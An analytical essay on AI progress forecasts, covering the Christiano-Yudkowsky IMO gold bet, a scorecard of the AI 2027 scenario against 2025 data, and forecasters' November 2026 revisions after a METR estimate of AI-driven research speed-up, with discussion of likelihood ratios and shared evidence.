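Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave probabilities for only one of their disagreements, which was about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in advance in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

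If an AI succeeded, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since a bit is a factor of two. If no AI succeeded, the ratio would be 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Willison (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google model got the same score by solving the same five problems. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

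Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's, but he also thought the result unlikely, giving it a 16% chance. Other experts had expected even slower progress. In 2021, the OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Christiano had also written that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. He thought losing would suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. But he added that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automatic theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

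By 2024 there was something closer to a trend, and the gold medal a year later was fast progress but not far from it. Willison notes that Google DeepMind reached the silver standard in 2024 by solving four problems out of six. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 a single model solved five within the contest's two 4.5-hour sessions.

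A gold medal also requires a minimum score, so a small improvement can turn silver into gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or shown more of what they could do. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, and neither model solved it in 2025.

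People who expected rapid but continuous progress and people who expected sudden jumps could both have given gold by 2025 a 30% chance. The result would then favor neither view over the other (a likelihood ratio of one), though it counts heavily against the expectation of slow progress. Two companies reached the same score at nearly the same time, so the result does not support the idea that one project would leave all the others behind.

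A larger set of bets would have been better evidence. Christiano looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could also clearly lose, but they found none that would be settled before the end of the world. Yudkowsky suggested two events that looked more likely on Christiano's view: a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion of spending to train one model. Neither has happened, and both could still be years away even if Christiano is right.

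### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario for the following years. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered the scenario somewhat faster than their median forecasts, but it contained many numbers they could later check.

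Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared 2025 with the scenario. If a quantity had grown half as much as forecast, its pace was 50%. The overall pace was about 65%, with large differences between subjects:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the best score was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
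- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast.
- The time horizon for coding tasks grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' original model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- AI's contribution to software research was well behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it had helped at the start.

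The 65% figure averages over subjects. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The forecasters reasonably preferred the lower figure so that one subject would not dominate, but the gap shows how much a single score depends on what the grader counts. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, put actual progress only about a month behind the scenario.

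At 65% of the forecast pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland and colleagues reported in August 2026 that their own forecasts had moved only slightly earlier since their previous update.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates for Anthropic to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They concluded that, by this measure, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Research speed-up had been one of the weakest parts of the scenario at the start of the year.

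The two grades are not on the same scale, because the 65% is an average over many quantities, while the five-month lead concerns one quantity at one company. The lead also depends on METR's judgement that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. With Tadepalli's figure of 44% instead, AI would have made progress only 1.4 times as fast, and the lead would shrink or might disappear.

### The revisions of November 2026

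METR's assessment led several forecasters to revise their views within weeks. The main milestone for Lifland and colleagues is a superhuman AI researcher, defined roughly as AI that a company would rather use without any human researchers than use the world's best human team without AI.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | Over 50% |
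| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | About 33% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that developers will not deliberately slow down. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

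Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report. The earliest, February 2027, came from the group's main model, after the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Before November, even Kokotajlo's version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by then.

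When a measurement is this unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 5% if it were not. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance of being real should then raise that to about 33%. Discarding every future that doesn't match the measurement treats the measurement as certain. February 2027 is therefore better read as the date that would follow if METR is right than as a forecast, and the group's overall forecast was later.

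Christiano's revision matters more for the old debate, because he had long been the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. In early 2022 he estimated about a 30% chance of a hard takeoff at any time. He now gives about the same chance to superintelligence within a single year. He told Patel that the risk of AI taking over in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

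Christiano describes an intelligence explosion inside a leading AI company and has not adopted the sudden-insight scenario. One of his main worries is that China could steal the company's models or methods during the explosion. In 2021 he already expected AI to speed up AI research in ever shorter steps. The biggest change is that he now thinks less time may separate those steps from superintelligence. Yudkowsky had argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month before AI which is great at it. Christiano's new forecast is closer to Yudkowsky's on timing, but the mechanism is still the feedback that Christiano himself had described.

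Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo about that feedback. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked both men about a runaway acceleration from software alone, which might bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is not good enough to give this a high probability, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. If they do, he thinks weaknesses such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn would disappear fairly quickly.

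Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts differ by a factor of at least four in odds, since 50% is 1:1 and 20% is 1:4. Both consider this a modest disagreement, because even Erdil's figure is high enough to require serious preparation. Kokotajlo allows for important new ideas, but expects AI systems in large companies to find them after research has already accelerated.

### How independent the new forecasts are

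These forecasts rely on overlapping evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single influence on their revision, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in that report. Several of their other methods also use data from Anthropic, including its own figures on how much research it has automated. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR overestimated AI's share of the speed-up, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

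Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes Christiano's new predictions as another prominent reaction to the METR report. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the changes, but argues that many people were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He worries that some have overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If he is right that people had updated too little before, the sudden change in November reflects their delay more than a sudden change in AI.

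The next year will test some of these views better than the past five years tested the older ones. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If either prediction fails, he too will have been overoptimistic about near-term progress, but the failure would be little evidence for or against the feedback loop.

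Christiano's one-in-three forecast is more directly relevant, but one of its two possible outcomes would be much stronger evidence than the other. Compared with a forecast that gives superintelligence within a year a 5% chance, his would be favored by a factor of nearly seven if it arrived and disfavored by a factor of only 1.4 if it did not. If AI companies slow down on purpose, as he wants them to, the forecast's condition will not be met and nobody will be able to score it.
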